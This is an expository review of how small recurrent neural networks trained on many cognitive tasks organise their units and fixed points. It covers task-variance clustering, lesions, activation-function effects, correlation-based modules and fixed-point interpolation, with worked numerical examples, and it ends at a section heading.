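Yang and colleagues needed a measure that does not depend on what a task involves to compare units across such different tasks. They ran the network without noise on many stimuli from one task. At each time step, they computed the variance of a unit's activity across the stimuli. They then averaged this variance over the trial, excluding the period before the first stimulus, to get the unit's task variance (TV) for that task.

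Suppose that a unit's activity in task A is 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6 for four stimulus directions, and stays at those values throughout. The mean is 0.6, so the task variance is (0.16 + 0 + 0.16 + 0)/4 = 0.08. If the activities in task B are 0.5, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the task variance there is 0.02. The fractional task variance (FTV) compares the two:

FTV(A, B) = (TV(A) − TV(B)) / (TV(A) + TV(B))

For this unit, the value is (0.08 − 0.02)/(0.08 + 0.02) = 0.6. A value of +1 means that the unit's activity depends on the stimulus only in task A, −1 means only in task B, and 0 means equally in both.

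FTV is a ratio, so a unit with task variances of 0.0004 and 0.0001 would also score 0.6, although it hardly responds to anything. Yang and colleagues therefore dropped units whose task variances added up to less than 0.001. They also accepted that the measure misses activity that doesn't vary with the stimulus. A unit that stays at 0.9 throughout task B, whatever the stimulus, has a task variance of zero there, even if other units depend on its steady input. The analysis therefore leaves out units that signal only the rule or only the passage of time.

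### Clusters and lesions

Yang and colleagues divided each remaining unit's twenty task variances by the largest of the twenty, so that only their relative sizes mattered. They then grouped the units with k-means clustering, which divides points into k groups so that each point is close to the average of its own group. They tried every value of k from 2 to 30 and kept the one with the best silhouette score. A unit's silhouette score is 1 minus the ratio of its average distance from its own cluster to its average distance from the nearest other cluster. A unit at distance 0.3 from its own cluster and 0.9 from the nearest other cluster scores 0.67.

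In the example network, the activity of units in the same cluster varied mostly in the same subset of tasks. The paper's text gives about 15 clusters, whereas its map of the example network shows 12. The exact number matters little because the argument is based on the few clusters with a recognisable role.

Yang and colleagues then lesioned each cluster in turn by setting the outgoing weights of all its units to zero, and tested the network on all twenty tasks:

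- One cluster was specialised for the Anti family, and the damage from its lesion fell on those tasks.
- Two more were specialised for decisions, one for those that use modality 1 and the other for those that use modality 2.
- A further cluster varied in the delayed decision tasks and also in the ordinary ones, which suggests that the network compares two stimuli with the same units whether or not it has to remember the first.

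A second analysis, which measured variance separately in each task period, revealed a cluster of units that varied during the response but not during the stimulus. This cluster presumably helps to produce the response. Newly trained networks with the same settings gave similar results.

This is fairly good evidence by the standards for a double dissociation. Yang and colleagues picked the clusters from task variance before testing any lesions, and the two modality clusters dissociate from each other. But the tasks that a lesion spares are less informative than the ones it damages, because removing a softplus unit that is silent throughout a task cannot harm that task. The stronger evidence is that several tasks that share a requirement fail together when the network loses a few units.

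### How pairs of tasks share units

Twenty tasks make 190 pairs, and each pair has its own distribution of FTV across the units. Yang and colleagues informally sorted these distributions into five kinds by shape.

| Relation | Distribution of FTV | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint | Peaks at −1 and +1, few units between | Anti and DM 1 |
| Inclusive | Strongly skewed to one side | DM 1 and Dly DM 1 |
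| Mixed | One broad hump around 0 | DM 1 and Ctx DM 1 |
| Disjoint-equal | Peaks at both ends and one at 0 | Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 |
| Disjoint-mixed | Peaks at both ends, the rest spread between | DMC and DNMC |

In the inclusive pair, every unit that varied in DM 1 also varied in Dly DM 1. This fits the idea that a task can be built from parts, with the delayed task using everything in the simpler one and adding a memory.

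Yang and colleagues tested what the groups do in the disjoint-equal pair by removing them. Using a version of the measure that runs from 0 to 1, they assigned units above 0.9 to group 1 (active in Ctx DM 1), units below 0.1 to group 2 (active in Ctx DM 2), and units between 0.4 and 0.6 to a shared group. Without group 1, the network could no longer do Ctx DM 1 but performed the other tasks as well as before, and removing group 2 had the same effect for Ctx DM 2. Removing the shared group damaged performance on all the decision tasks.

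This pattern results from the network's weights. Modality 1 projects strongly to group 1 and not to group 2. Groups 1 and 2 each excite themselves, inhibit each other and excite the shared group. The shared group also receives both modalities directly and matters most for the output. The rule input for Ctx DM 2 inhibits group 1 so strongly that it falls silent in that task, and the rule input for Ctx DM 1 does the same to group 2. The network selects the relevant modality largely by switching off the units that carry the other one, whereas Mante and colleagues' network let the irrelevant signal in and cancelled it afterwards.

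These distributions depend on looking at single units. As a control, Yang and colleagues multiplied the activity of each network by a random rotation and computed FTV again, and the new distributions were clearly different. In the two-unit example described earlier, the units have FTVs of +1 and −1 before the rotation. Afterwards both FTVs are 0 if the two quantities vary equally, so the disjoint pair has become a mixed one.

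### Task vectors

Yang and colleagues also compared tasks by the state of the whole network. For each task, they averaged this state over all stimuli at the end of the stimulus period and called the result the task vector. The step from the Go vector to the Dly Go vector was very similar to the step from Anti to Dly Anti, so the four vectors sit roughly at the corners of a square. The same held for the step from Ctx DM 1 to Ctx DM 2 and the step between the delayed versions of those tasks. They found the first pattern in 20 networks and the second in 40.

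The first step presumably reflects the need to remember, and the second reflects which modality to ignore. Task vectors don't refer to single units, so the rotation that destroys the clusters would not destroy them. They are also averaged over stimuli, which removes the variation that task variance records, so they measure what task variance leaves out.

A shared step means only that adding a memory requirement shifts the network's average state in the same direction in both cases. The two delayed tasks could still hold the angle on different rings of fixed points. Yang and colleagues tested part of the idea by adding and subtracting rule inputs, an experiment related to later work on learning new tasks through the input alone.

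### Why the activation function matters

To see when clusters form, Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks, one for each combination of four activation functions, two architectures, two ways of setting the initial weights, four strengths of a penalty on weights, and four strengths of a penalty on activity. The activation functions were softplus, ReLU, tanh and rectified tanh, which replaces the negative half of tanh with zero. The architectures were an ordinary recurrent network and a gated one, in which learned gates control how fast each unit changes and how much it influences the others.

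Among the networks that reached 90% on every task, the number of clusters ranged from 2 to 30, the full range the procedure allowed. The activation function affected this number the most. More than 80% of the softplus and ReLU networks had over five clusters, while about 80% of the tanh and rectified-tanh networks had two. The silhouette score is defined only for two or more clusters, so a result of two may mean that there are no real groups.

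None of the ordinary tanh or rectified-tanh networks learned all twenty tasks, which removes 64 of the 256 networks from the comparison. Every unclustered tanh network in the count is therefore gated. Gating probably doesn't explain the lack of clusters, since architecture had much less effect on the number of clusters among softplus and ReLU networks. But the comparison can't show whether an ordinary tanh network that learned all twenty tasks would also lack clusters.

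The FTV distributions differed too. For pairs of tasks that were disjoint in softplus networks, the distribution in gated tanh networks typically had a single narrow peak, meaning that every unit was about equally involved in both tasks. Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison of Anti and DM 1 in networks trained on eleven of the tasks. By their measure, 74% of the units in softplus networks were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in tanh networks.

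Yang and colleagues left the reason open. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible answer. It considers networks whose units must have non-negative activity and whose average squared activity is penalised, and works out when giving each unit one variable lowers the penalty. Suppose that two uncorrelated variables have mean zero and run from −1 to 1. A unit that carries one of them needs a constant bias of 1 to stay non-negative, so the biases of two such units add 1² + 1² = 2 to the penalty. A unit that carries the sum of the two variables needs a bias of 2 if both can be at −1 together, which adds 2² = 4. The rest of the penalty is the same in both cases, so separate units give the lower total. If the two variables are never very low at the same time, and their sum never falls below −1.2, the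 mixed unit needs a bias of only 1.2, which adds 1.44, and mixing gives the lower total.

Whether a network represents variables in separate units therefore depends on whether the variables reach their extremes together, rather than on whether they are statistically independent. Dorrell and colleagues proved an exact version of this condition for linear networks and found the same trends in nonlinear ones, including recurrent networks. In one experiment, a ReLU network was given an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which region of the image the pixel was in and where in that region. Separate units came to encode the two answers when activity was non-negative and both activity and weights were penalised, but not without these constraints. A tanh unit can go negative and needs no bias, so this reason for separating variables does not apply to it.

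The theory doesn't fit the twenty-task results completely. Networks with rectified tanh units had few clusters, even though their activity is never negative either. Under the theory, the strength of the penalty on activity should matter a great deal, but Yang and colleagues found that it had little effect. Applying a linear theory to separate tasks is also a problem, because a variable that matters only in task A and one that matters only in task B never reach their minimum together, and in the linear case that favours mixing. In a softplus network, however, the rule input can silence a unit in every task that doesn't need it, a possibility the linear theory leaves out.

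Yang and colleagues instead divided activation functions into those that level off at high input (tanh and rectified tanh) and those that keep rising. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, give a reason to doubt this division. They trained hundreds of networks with ReLU, sigmoid or tanh units on three tasks, mainly a context-dependent decision task like that of Mante and colleagues. The sigmoid function levels off at both ends but is never negative. If levelling off were decisive, sigmoid networks should resemble tanh networks, but they resembled ReLU networks. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, the units' response profiles spread out along the arms of a cross, while in tanh networks most units sat in one central clump with a few outliers.

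To find the mechanism, Tolmachev and Engel fitted a small recurrent circuit to the activity of each of the ten best networks of every type. In the ReLU and sigmoid circuits, the context signal inhibits the nodes that carry the irrelevant stimulus, much as the rule inputs silence groups 1 and 2 in the twenty-task network. In the tanh circuits, the context signal drives those nodes to the flat top of the tanh curve, where they are fully active but further input makes no difference. It drives the relevant nodes to the flat bottom, from which a stimulus can lift them.

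Sigmoid and rectified tanh both level off and are both non-negative, but they gave opposite results in the two studies. That could be because one study trained each network on a single task and the other on twenty, or because all the successful rectified-tanh networks were gated. Tolmachev and Engel also found that activity differed between activation functions in untrained networks with random weights, and that training amplified these differences. So some of the effect on unit clusters may come from how each function turns random input into activity before any training.

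### Learning the tasks one after another

All the networks so far practised every task from the beginning. An adult animal learns tasks in sequence, so Yang and colleagues trained further networks on seven of the tasks in turn, with 400,000 trials for each. (They trained DM 1 and DM 2 together, and likewise Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2.) An ordinary network tends to lose earlier tasks when it learns later ones. To prevent that, they added a penalty to the training error:

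c · Σ Ω_k (θ_k − θ̃_k)²

Here θ_k is the current value of weight k and θ̃_k is its value at the end of the previous task. The importance Ω_k is large if changes to that weight greatly reduced the error on earlier tasks, and c sets the overall strength. Training can still change unimportant weights freely, but the original tasks were too difficult to learn this way, so Yang and colleagues made the differences between stimuli ten times larger and used ReLU units.

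With the penalty, most units took part in both Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2. The FTV distribution had one strong peak in the middle and only small ones at the ends, instead of three clear peaks. Networks in which only some weights could change gave a similar result, which suggests that restricting the weights caused the overlap, rather than the particular penalty. A network that must preserve old weights is less free to build a separate group for each new task, so it has to reuse the units it has.

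Yang and colleagues then computed FTV for the neurons that Mante and colleagues had recorded in monkeys. The distribution had one broad hump, more like that of networks trained in sequence than that of networks trained on everything at once. Yang and colleagues suggest that adult brains may not reach the best circuit for a new task because they also have to protect old skills. The comparison is rough, partly because they had to merge 36 stimulus conditions into four to keep noise from dominating the variance. The recordings are compatible with their explanation but don't rule out others, since tanh networks produce a single hump without any sequential training.

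### What the clusters leave open

The lesions don't explain why related tasks fail together. The weights partly explain this for the two context tasks, but Yang and colleagues offer no comparable account for the Anti cluster, so it remains unclear when in the trial the network reverses the direction. Driscoll and colleagues later explained such lesion effects by the fixed points that disappear when a cluster is lesioned.

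A cluster of units with similar roles need not be a module in the anatomical sense. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 units on a square grid, trained them on the same twenty tasks with a penalty on long connections, and let the training procedure swap units to shorten the wiring. Clusters based on task variance then formed patches on the grid that were much more compact than in 10,000 random shuffles of the units. In networks trained without the distance penalty, the clusters were as scattered as in the shuffles, as expected when a unit's position has no effect on training.

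Liu and colleagues raise two points that matter more for the original study. Citing Khona and others, they note that a network can solve all twenty tasks when each unit's only recurrent connection is to itself. Each memory would then work like the one-unit memory described earlier, with many units doing similar jobs side by side. Yang and colleagues' main network began training with only these self-connections, each at a weight of 0.5. Liu and colleagues also warn that clusters may reflect correlations in the inputs and could vanish when those change. In a larger set of 84 tasks that does require connections between units, their penalty again produced compact patches.

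The tanh networks may have components even though they show no clusters. Yang and colleagues wrote only that methods based on state space and dynamics might suit networks without clusters better, not that such networks have no components. Their rotation control hides clusters that are certainly there, so a lack of visible clusters doesn't rule out components. Saha and colleagues later found separable subspaces in tanh networks where lesioning units had failed.

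### Grouping units by correlation instead

Yang and colleagues' analysis can put two units in the same cluster even if their activities always change in opposite directions. If one unit's activity is x and the other's is 1 − x, they have the same task variance in every task but a correlation of −1. *Functional connectivity modules in recurrent neural networks* (Tanner, Mansour L. and colleagues, 2023) groups units by correlation, which separates such pairs.

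The researchers trained networks of 100 units, mostly on one of two simple tasks. In the decision task, the network receives two noisy signals and must report which has the higher mean. In the go versus no-go task, it must remember which of two signals it received. The researchers then computed the correlation between the activities of each pair of units over many trials, and divided the units into modules with a standard method, the Louvain algorithm. The algorithm searches for the division with the highest modularity, Q, which is higher when units within modules correlate more strongly than expected by chance.

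In the decision network this gave four modules. Two responded to the start and end of the trial. The other two tracked the accumulated difference between the signals, one rising when signal 1 was ahead and the other when signal 2 was. When Tanner and colleagues removed the connections from one of these last two modules to the output, accuracy fell to almost zero on trials where signal 1 was the right answer and did not change on the others. Removing the other module's output connections had the opposite effect.

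That is a double dissociation between two answers within one task, not between two tasks. It is also almost guaranteed, because removing the connections that push the output towards signal 1 will stop the network from giving that answer.

Tanner and colleagues added a second, more informative experiment in a 2024 revision of the paper. They fed the network a strong, steady signal on one input and noted where the state came to rest. They then removed up to 200 of the strongest excitatory connections inside one module. Damage to module 1 left the state closer to the boundary between the two decisions when signal 1 was strong, but had little effect when signal 2 was strong. Damage to module 2 did the opposite, on average across 100 networks.

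The decision network also shows that the number of modules found depends on the method. Its fixed points form a line attractor, as in Mante and colleagues' network. Analysing the dynamics reveals one component that stores one number. Sorting units by correlation gives two modules, because the activity of some units rises along the line while that of others falls. Clustering by task variance would probably merge the two, since it ignores whether activity rises or falls.

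### Are the boundaries real?

Tanner and colleagues assign each unit to exactly one module in any one analysis, but the assignment isn't permanent. They trained a network on both tasks and found that they could tell which task it was doing just from how the units were grouped, so at least some units change modules with the task. They also don't regard the modules as fully independent. They borrow Herbert Simon's term "nearly decomposable" for a system in which removing one part has mostly isolated effects.

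They prefer such groups to principal components because an experimenter can remove one group and leave the others intact. Every principal component involves every unit, so removing the units behind one component removes all the others as well. This is a strong argument for experiments on brains, where experimenters can silence cells, but a much weaker one for artificial networks, where they can ablate a subspace instead.

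The edge is also partly a product of the algorithm, which gives every unit a label whether or not there is a gap between groups. This is easiest to see in the 2023 report by Tanner and colleagues that modules exist before training, in networks with random weights, because of the sign and size of the input weights. Suppose each unit adds up two independent inputs of equal variance, using its own two weights. The correlation between two units is then the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, so units whose weights have the same signs tend to rise and fall together. This gives four modules, one for each combination of signs, and the relative size of the two weights divides them further.

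Two units with weights of (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1) lie on opposite sides of such a boundary but have a correlation of 0.98, while two with weights of (1, 0.1) and (0.1, 1) lie in the same quadrant but have a correlation of only 0.20. The signs therefore describe the groups well on average, but a unit near a boundary could as easily belong to the group on the other side. Grouping by sign also becomes unworkable with more inputs, since 20 inputs give about a million combinations of signs. For larger networks, Tanner and colleagues group units by the cosines themselves.

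Recurrent connections then change the pattern of activity that the inputs produce. In a trained decision network, the similarity of two units' input weights had a correlation of 0.51 with the correlation of their activities, accounting for about a quarter of the variation. Modules based on input weights alone fitted the recurrent activity better than any of 1,000 random regroupings did (Q = 0.33). Tanner and colleagues found a related pattern in brains, where cortical regions with similar connections from the thalamus tended to be active together. The pattern was clearer in mice than in humans.

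If groups of correlated units are present before training, finding them afterwards is not evidence that the network has learned a reusable component. The same doubt applies, less strongly, to clusters based on task variance. Yang and colleagues compared their clusters with randomly rotated activity, which tests whether the groups line up with single units. Comparing them with an untrained network would better test whether learning produced them. This objection applies less to the lesion results, because an untrained network cannot do the tasks and so has no performance for a lesion to reduce.

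In the 2024 revision, Tanner and colleagues also compared the modules with the Jacobian, whose rows describe how each unit responds to small changes in all the others. For every pair of units, they compared the similarity of the two rows with the correlation of the units' activities. Near fixed points, these two measures were weakly related, with an average correlation across 50 networks of 0.13 in the decision task and 0.18 in go versus no-go. Using the average Jacobian along the network's actual trajectories raised the figures to 0.40 and 0.27. Correlated activity reflects the whole trial, including periods when an input is moving the network's state, but the fixed points for a single constant input cover only part of that.

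## Following fixed points as the input changes: one-task and two-task memory networks

The input is constant within each task period, so each period is in effect a separate dynamical system with its own fixed points. Driscoll and colleagues therefore search for fixed points in each period separately.

These systems are hard to compare. Suppose the search finds a ring of fixed points in the memory period and another ring, elsewhere in state space, in the response period. They could be two structures, or one structure that the change in input has moved. The same ambiguity applies to the two line attractors in Mante and colleagues' network. To tell these cases apart, Driscoll and colleagues gradually change one input into the other and follow the fixed points along the way.

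### Mixing two inputs

The method, input interpolation, uses a weighted mixture of two inputs:

u(α) = (1 − α) u₁ + α u₂

Here α rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which gives 21 inputs, including the two real ones. Driscoll and colleagues hold each mixture constant and search for the network's fixed points under that input. Between the tasks MemoryAnti and MemoryPro, for example, one entry of the rule input falls from 1 to 0 while another rises from 0 to 1.

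A search can return anything from a few fixed points to hundreds, and most of them may have nothing to do with the period in question. To decide which one to follow, Driscoll and colleagues do this at each value of α:

1. Run the network with the mixed input from the start of the context period to the end of the period of interest.
2. Pick the fixed point closest to the final state. They call it the relevant fixed point, because a point that the state moves towards probably matters for the computation.
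3. Measure its distance from the relevant fixed point at the previous value of α.
4. Compute the Jacobian there and record the largest real part among its eigenvalues.

The motif counts as shared if the fixed points change smoothly from one end of the input range to the other, and as two distinct motifs if there is a bifurcation on the way.

The one-unit memory described earlier shows why the distance in the third step must be interpreted carefully. Let the unit follow h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + b) and start each trial at 0, with b = −0.3 in task A and b = +0.3 in task B. Both tasks have two stable points with an unstable point between them. In task A the unstable point is at +0.31, so the unit starts below it and falls to −0.98. In task B the unstable point is at −0.31, so the unit starts above it and climbs to +0.98. All three fixed points exist at every step from A to B, so there is no bifurcation.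 But the relevant fixed point jumps from −0.96 to +0.96 halfway, when the unstable point passes the unit's starting state. A large jump can therefore mean that the state has switched to a different fixed point, even though the fixed points have hardly changed.

### A network trained only on MemoryPro

Driscoll and colleagues first applied the method to a network of 256 softplus units that had learned only MemoryPro, the task of responding towards a remembered stimulus.

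In the context period, before any stimulus, they found one fixed point in the middle of a ring of others. The state settles at the central point. The ring has no role yet, but it must already exist because the context and memory periods have the same input and therefore the same fixed points.

During the stimulus period, each stimulus direction is a different input and needs its own fixed-point search. The state leaves the centre and moves towards a fixed point whose position depends on the stimulus direction. These movements are perpendicular to the readout weights, so the network can encode the direction without responding too early.

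When the stimulus ends, the original fixed points return. The state now starts away from the centre and moves to the ring, where its position preserves the angle.

In the response period, the fixation input drops to 0, and the search finds a ring of fixed points with a different orientation. The ring now overlaps with the readout weights, so each position on it produces an output in the corresponding direction.

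To compare the two rings, Driscoll and colleagues interpolated between the memory and response inputs. These differ only in the fixation input, so they lowered it from 1 to 0 and kept the rest fixed. They found an approximate ring at every step, and it turned gradually from one orientation to the other. They conclude that the network uses one ring attractor both to store the angle and to produce the response.

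A simplified version with four directions shows how a rotation can do this. Let m₁ and m₂ be two directions that the readout ignores, and r₁ and r₂ the two that it reads. The state that stores the angle θ is

h = cos φ (sin θ m₁ + cos θ m₂) + sin φ (sin θ r₁ + cos θ r₂)

where φ is the tilt of the ring. For θ = 60 degrees, the output is (0, 0) when φ is 0, (0.61, 0.35) when φ is 45 degrees, and (0.87, 0.5) when φ is 90 degrees. The last of these is the correct response. The stored angle is the same throughout, and only its effect on the output changes.

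### Adding the opposite response

The MemoryAnti task does not specify when in the trial a network must reverse the direction. Driscoll and colleagues trained another 256-unit network on interleaved batches of MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, then interpolated between the two rule inputs in each period of the trial.

The context period looked much as before. At every mixture of the two rules, the network had one stable fixed point, where the state settled, and the ring it would need later.

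The tasks diverged in the stimulus period. For a given stimulus, the network had two stable fixed points and an unstable one between them at every intermediate rule input. The unstable point moved smoothly as the rule input changed, and the state moved away from it towards one stable point in MemoryPro and towards the other in MemoryAnti, much as shifting the unstable point in the one-unit example leads to opposite results.

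From then on, both tasks used the same ring for memory and response, and the state's position on the ring corresponded to the response direction. After a stimulus at 60 degrees, the network stores 60 degrees in MemoryPro and 240 degrees in MemoryAnti. In MemoryAnti it therefore reverses the direction while the stimulus is on, so the two tasks need no separate machinery afterward. Yang and colleagues' lesions had not determined when the reversal happens.

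Driscoll and colleagues describe the fixed points as shared in all periods, including the stimulus period. This reasonably describes the whole set of fixed points, but the two tasks still end the stimulus period at different ones. The fixed points are shared in the sense that both tasks have a common arrangement of them, and a small shift in that arrangement is enough to change which one the network reaches.

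### Larger networks without noise

Driscoll and colleagues were surprised to find that networks still shared motifs between the two tasks when they were almost ten times as large and had no noise in the inputs or the units. They trained these networks because a small network might reuse its ring only because it lacks the capacity for two. Noise could also encourage reuse, since it makes closely packed structures harder to keep apart.

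The arrangement of the fixed points varied between networks, but across networks, fixed points persisted as the input changed and related tasks often used the same ones. The analysis usually covered three to five networks per condition, each with different random starting weights. That is enough to show that the result isn't specific to one network, but too few to say how often exceptions occur.

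The experiment counts against the idea that networks share a ring between tasks because they run out of units, but other pressures could still lead to sharing. Neither task rewards the network for building a second ring, and gradient descent may extend a structure that already works. The networks' standard training also penalises high activity and large weights, and a second ring could increase that penalty even when there are units to spare. Driscoll and colleagues suspect that the tasks' overlapping requirements are the main cause, though they allow that gradient descent could play a role.

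### How much does a smooth path prove?

A fixed point usually survives a small change of input. If the Jacobian J has no eigenvalue equal to 1, a small change du moves the fixed point by

dh* = (I − J)⁻¹ (∂F/∂u) du

and does not destroy it. Some persistence is therefore to be expected in any network of this type, and if two inputs have nearly the same effect on the units, their fixed points will almost certainly connect. A smooth path is stronger evidence when the inputs at its ends have very different effects.

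The formula does not guarantee this for a ring attractor. One eigenvalue is close to 1 at every point on the ring, so a slight change in the input can remove most of the fixed points. The ring's survival at all 21 inputs is therefore more informative than the survival of a single stable point would be.

The network never had to perform a task with the intermediate inputs, which complicates the interpretation. Driscoll and colleagues take this as a point in favour of sharing. Training did not directly require a ring at a fixation input of 0.5, yet the ring is there, as one would expect if the two ends belong to one structure. Their standard networks did briefly receive such values during training, because the noise on each input had a standard deviation of about 0.3. The noise-free networks did not, and their fixed points still connected.

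A break in the path is harder to interpret. If the ring disappeared at 0.5 and returned at 0.3, performance on the real tasks would not suffer, so training would not have penalized it. The search can also miss a fixed point at one step, which would look like a break.

Even a genuine bifurcation shows only that the fixed points don't change smoothly along one path between the inputs. With two rule inputs, the straight path goes from (1, 0) through (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Another path could turn the second rule fully on before turning the first off, passing through (1, 1). Driscoll and colleagues point out that a different path might be smooth and that nobody can check every path, so their method cannot prove that two motifs are separate.

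In the single-unit example, let w be the unit's weight on itself, and suppose a second input can lower w. (In a full network, inputs can similarly weaken feedback by moving units to flatter parts of their activation functions.) Conditions A and B both have w = 2, with b = −0.6 in A and b = +0.6 in B. Each condition has only one fixed point, at −0.99 in A and +0.99 in B.

On the straight path from A to B, a new pair of fixed points appears at b ≈ −0.533, and the original stable point merges with the unstable one and vanishes at b ≈ +0.533. By the criterion, A and B are distinct. But another path from A to B lowers w to 0.5, raises b from −0.6 to +0.6, and then returns w to 2. This path has exactly one fixed point throughout, which moves smoothly from −0.99 to +0.99.

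Accepting any path that works would mean treating two opposite responses as a single fixed point, because the detour connects them. With 20 inputs to vary, similar detours might connect many fixed points that serve different purposes. Testing only straight paths avoids this, but the choice of a straight path is a convention. The criterion is most useful for comparing pairs of tasks, when some connect along the straight path and others, tested the same way, do not.

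### Is the ring really made of fixed points?

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) re-examined a 256-unit network of the same design performing MemoryPro. They looked for a low-dimensional surface that attracts nearby trajectories and fitted equations for the motion on it. Two coordinates and cubic polynomials were enough to describe the main dynamics during the memory period.

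Their reduced model has a closed curve where Driscoll and colleagues saw a ring of fixed points. Only two points on the curve are fixed, one stable and one unstable. Elsewhere on the curve, the state drifts slowly from the unstable point towards the stable one, along either side. Another unstable fixed point lies inside the curve, and the state can leave it in two independent directions.

Such a network would eventually lose almost every angle, because nearly all states on the curve drift to the same point. Whether that matters depends on how fast they drift. Suppose the drift is proportional to the sine of the angular distance from the stable point. To keep the error within the permitted 18 degrees over the longest delay of 1.6 seconds, the time constant near the stable point must be at least about five seconds. With steps of 20 milliseconds, this corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.996,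 which is easy to mistake for 1. Driscoll and colleagues state that they included slow points, and they accepted values of q (half the squared distance the state moves in one step) from 10⁻¹⁵ up to 10⁻³.

Marraffa and colleagues' curve is also more robust than a continuous ring of exact fixed points. Almost any small change to the weights would break such a ring into a few isolated fixed points with slow motion between them. The curve survives small changes because states move onto it faster than they move along it. This would explain how a ring can appear to persist through a whole interpolation.

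Counting fixed points can therefore give the wrong answer about whether a motif is shared. Marraffa and colleagues found a clear example in a 100-unit network trained on a version of Mante and colleagues' context-dependent decision task. They varied the relevant stimulus from −0.15 to +0.15. The two fixed points that represent the choices were present throughout, but four fold bifurcations occurred between about −0.015 and +0.020. Two of these each created a pair of fixed points, and the other two each removed a pair. The curve along which the state moves to its decision persisted, changing shape smoothly. Under the rule that a bifurcation separates motifs, weak evidence for one choice and weak evidence for the other would use different motifs, although both belong to the same decision in the same task.

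In the same network, they also mixed the two context inputs while the stimuli favoured opposite choices. The number and stability of the fixed points did not change, but the unstable point moved along the curve. A state starting near zero switched from one choice to the other when the two contexts had equal weight. This suggests that the network uses one structure for both contexts and that the context input adjusts it. It doesn't fully settle the question about the two lines that Mante and colleagues found, because those were found in a different network with the stimuli off.

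### The same task in a network that knows fifteen

In *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations*, Hazelden and Shea-Brown (2026) repeated the interpolation between memory and response in a network trained on fifteen tasks. For MemoryPro, they found fixed points from many starting states and followed each one as the fixation input changed.

In the two-task network, near a fixation input of 1, the value in the memory period, there was a family of fixed points with an eigenvalue close to 1, and trajectories formed a ring. At 0, the value in the response period, there was a single stable fixed point, and trajectories from different starting states collapsed towards it. Fixed points changed stability between these two values. In the one-task network, by contrast, the ring turned smoothly as the input changed and was still there at the end.

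A network with only one stable point in the response period can still respond correctly if the state approaches that point slowly enough. The response lasts at most 700 milliseconds, or 35 steps of 20 milliseconds, so the network only has to preserve the direction for that long. The studies may also disagree partly because they count different things. If a network has a closed curve with one stable point, like the one Marraffa and colleagues describe, a search that accepts slow points will find a ring, but running the network for long enough will show the state collapsing to the stable point. Training on fifteen tasks instead of one could also have produced a different solution. On the strict criterion, though, the path in Hazelden and Shea-Brown's network is broken, so we can't assume that the rotating ring describes every network that performs MemoryPro.

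They were mainly interested in another measure, how strongly the states in a trial depend on small changes to the weights. Near a bifurcation, the effects of such a change accumulate over time steps. If each step multiplies earlier effects by 0.9, the total levels off at ten times the effect of one step, but if the factor is 1, the total reaches 80 times that effect after 80 steps. In MemoryPro, this sensitivity peaked over the same range of fixation inputs in which the fixed points changed stability.

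One can compute the sensitivity without finding any fixed points, so it could help locate the inputs worth searching carefully. It cannot replace the search, because slow motion raises the sensitivity even without a true bifurcation. Hazelden and Shea-Brown accept that the sensitivity alone doesn't establish that two tasks share a motif.

### Memory without fixed points

All these networks store the angle on something like a ring, but Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, found that a memory does not need fixed points, or even slow points. They trained ordinary tanh networks on three standard tasks, including context-dependent integration and the three-bit memory, with ten random seeds at each of four scales of initial weights. On the integration task, the ordinary networks all learned the familiar solution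 with two line attractors.

They then trained further networks with a penalty for resembling an ordinary one. The penalty was high if a linear map could predict the ordinary network's activity from the new network's activity. They left out the activity that affects the output, since two networks that both solve the task must agree there. If the penalty had instead measured how well the ordinary network predicts the new one, a new network could have kept the penalty low by adding large amounts of irrelevant activity to the old solution.

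The penalised networks learned the tasks without relying on fixed-point attractors or slow points. On the integration task, for example, the search found only unstable points with oscillations around them, and the network did not use these, at least directly, to remember the running total. Across the tasks, the penalised networks tended to hold information in changing patterns of activity, so following their fixed points would explain little about their memory.

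By analogy, the ring in MemoryPro may be a solution that ordinary training tends to produce, rather than one the task requires. That would also help explain the larger noise-free networks. If training generally tends to produce simple arrangements of fixed points, we would expect a network to reuse a ring even when it has ample room for another.

### Recovering the fixed points from activity alone

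The analyses so far all require the network's weights, which nobody has for a brain. In *JEDI*, Jamkhandi, Korojy and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the fixed points of MemoryPro from recorded activity. Their method trains a second network to generate the weights of a recurrent network that reproduces the recordings. For each trial, it learns a short list of numbers, the context vector, and converts it into a low-rank recurrent weight matrix.

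They tested it on a tanh network whose fixed points they could check. The network had learned its tasks under a protocol from *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of artificial datasets for judging such methods. The 2,880 trials combined 36 stimulus angles, 20 variations of each angle and four task periods. The generated networks reproduced the activity well (R² = 0.94). The context vectors formed a separate ring for each task period, ordered by stimulus direction. The fixed points of the generated networks closely resembled the original ones, with a central point and an approximate ring.

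A good fit to the activity is weak evidence that a model has the right dynamics. Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce activity almost perfectly with the wrong dynamics, and that models with invented features sometimes fit better than models without them. The comparison of fixed points is therefore more important than the fit, although Jamkhandi and colleagues compare the points by looking at plots and do not give a numerical measure of agreement.

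Their design also limits what the recovered ring can show. In the original network, the weights are the same in every trial, and one memory input produces the whole ring. The generated networks have no external input, and each trial has its own weights. Jamkhandi and colleagues plot the fixed points from many trials together, so a ring in the plot could come from one network with many fixed points or from many networks with one fixed point each. Only the first would be a ring attractor. One could check by taking the weights generated for a single memory trial, starting that network from states that represent other angles, and seeing whether it stays in them.

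## Networks trained on fifteen tasks: shared and separate dynamical motifs

Following fixed points from one input to another shows whether two tasks share a ring, but a network trained on many tasks has too many pairs to check. The fifteen tasks used by Driscoll and colleagues have 49 periods, excluding context periods, and these form 1,176 pairs. They therefore began with a quicker comparison based on how much each unit's activity varies, and then followed the fixed points for a few pairs. Finally, they removed groups of units and searched for the fixed points again.

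### The variance matrix

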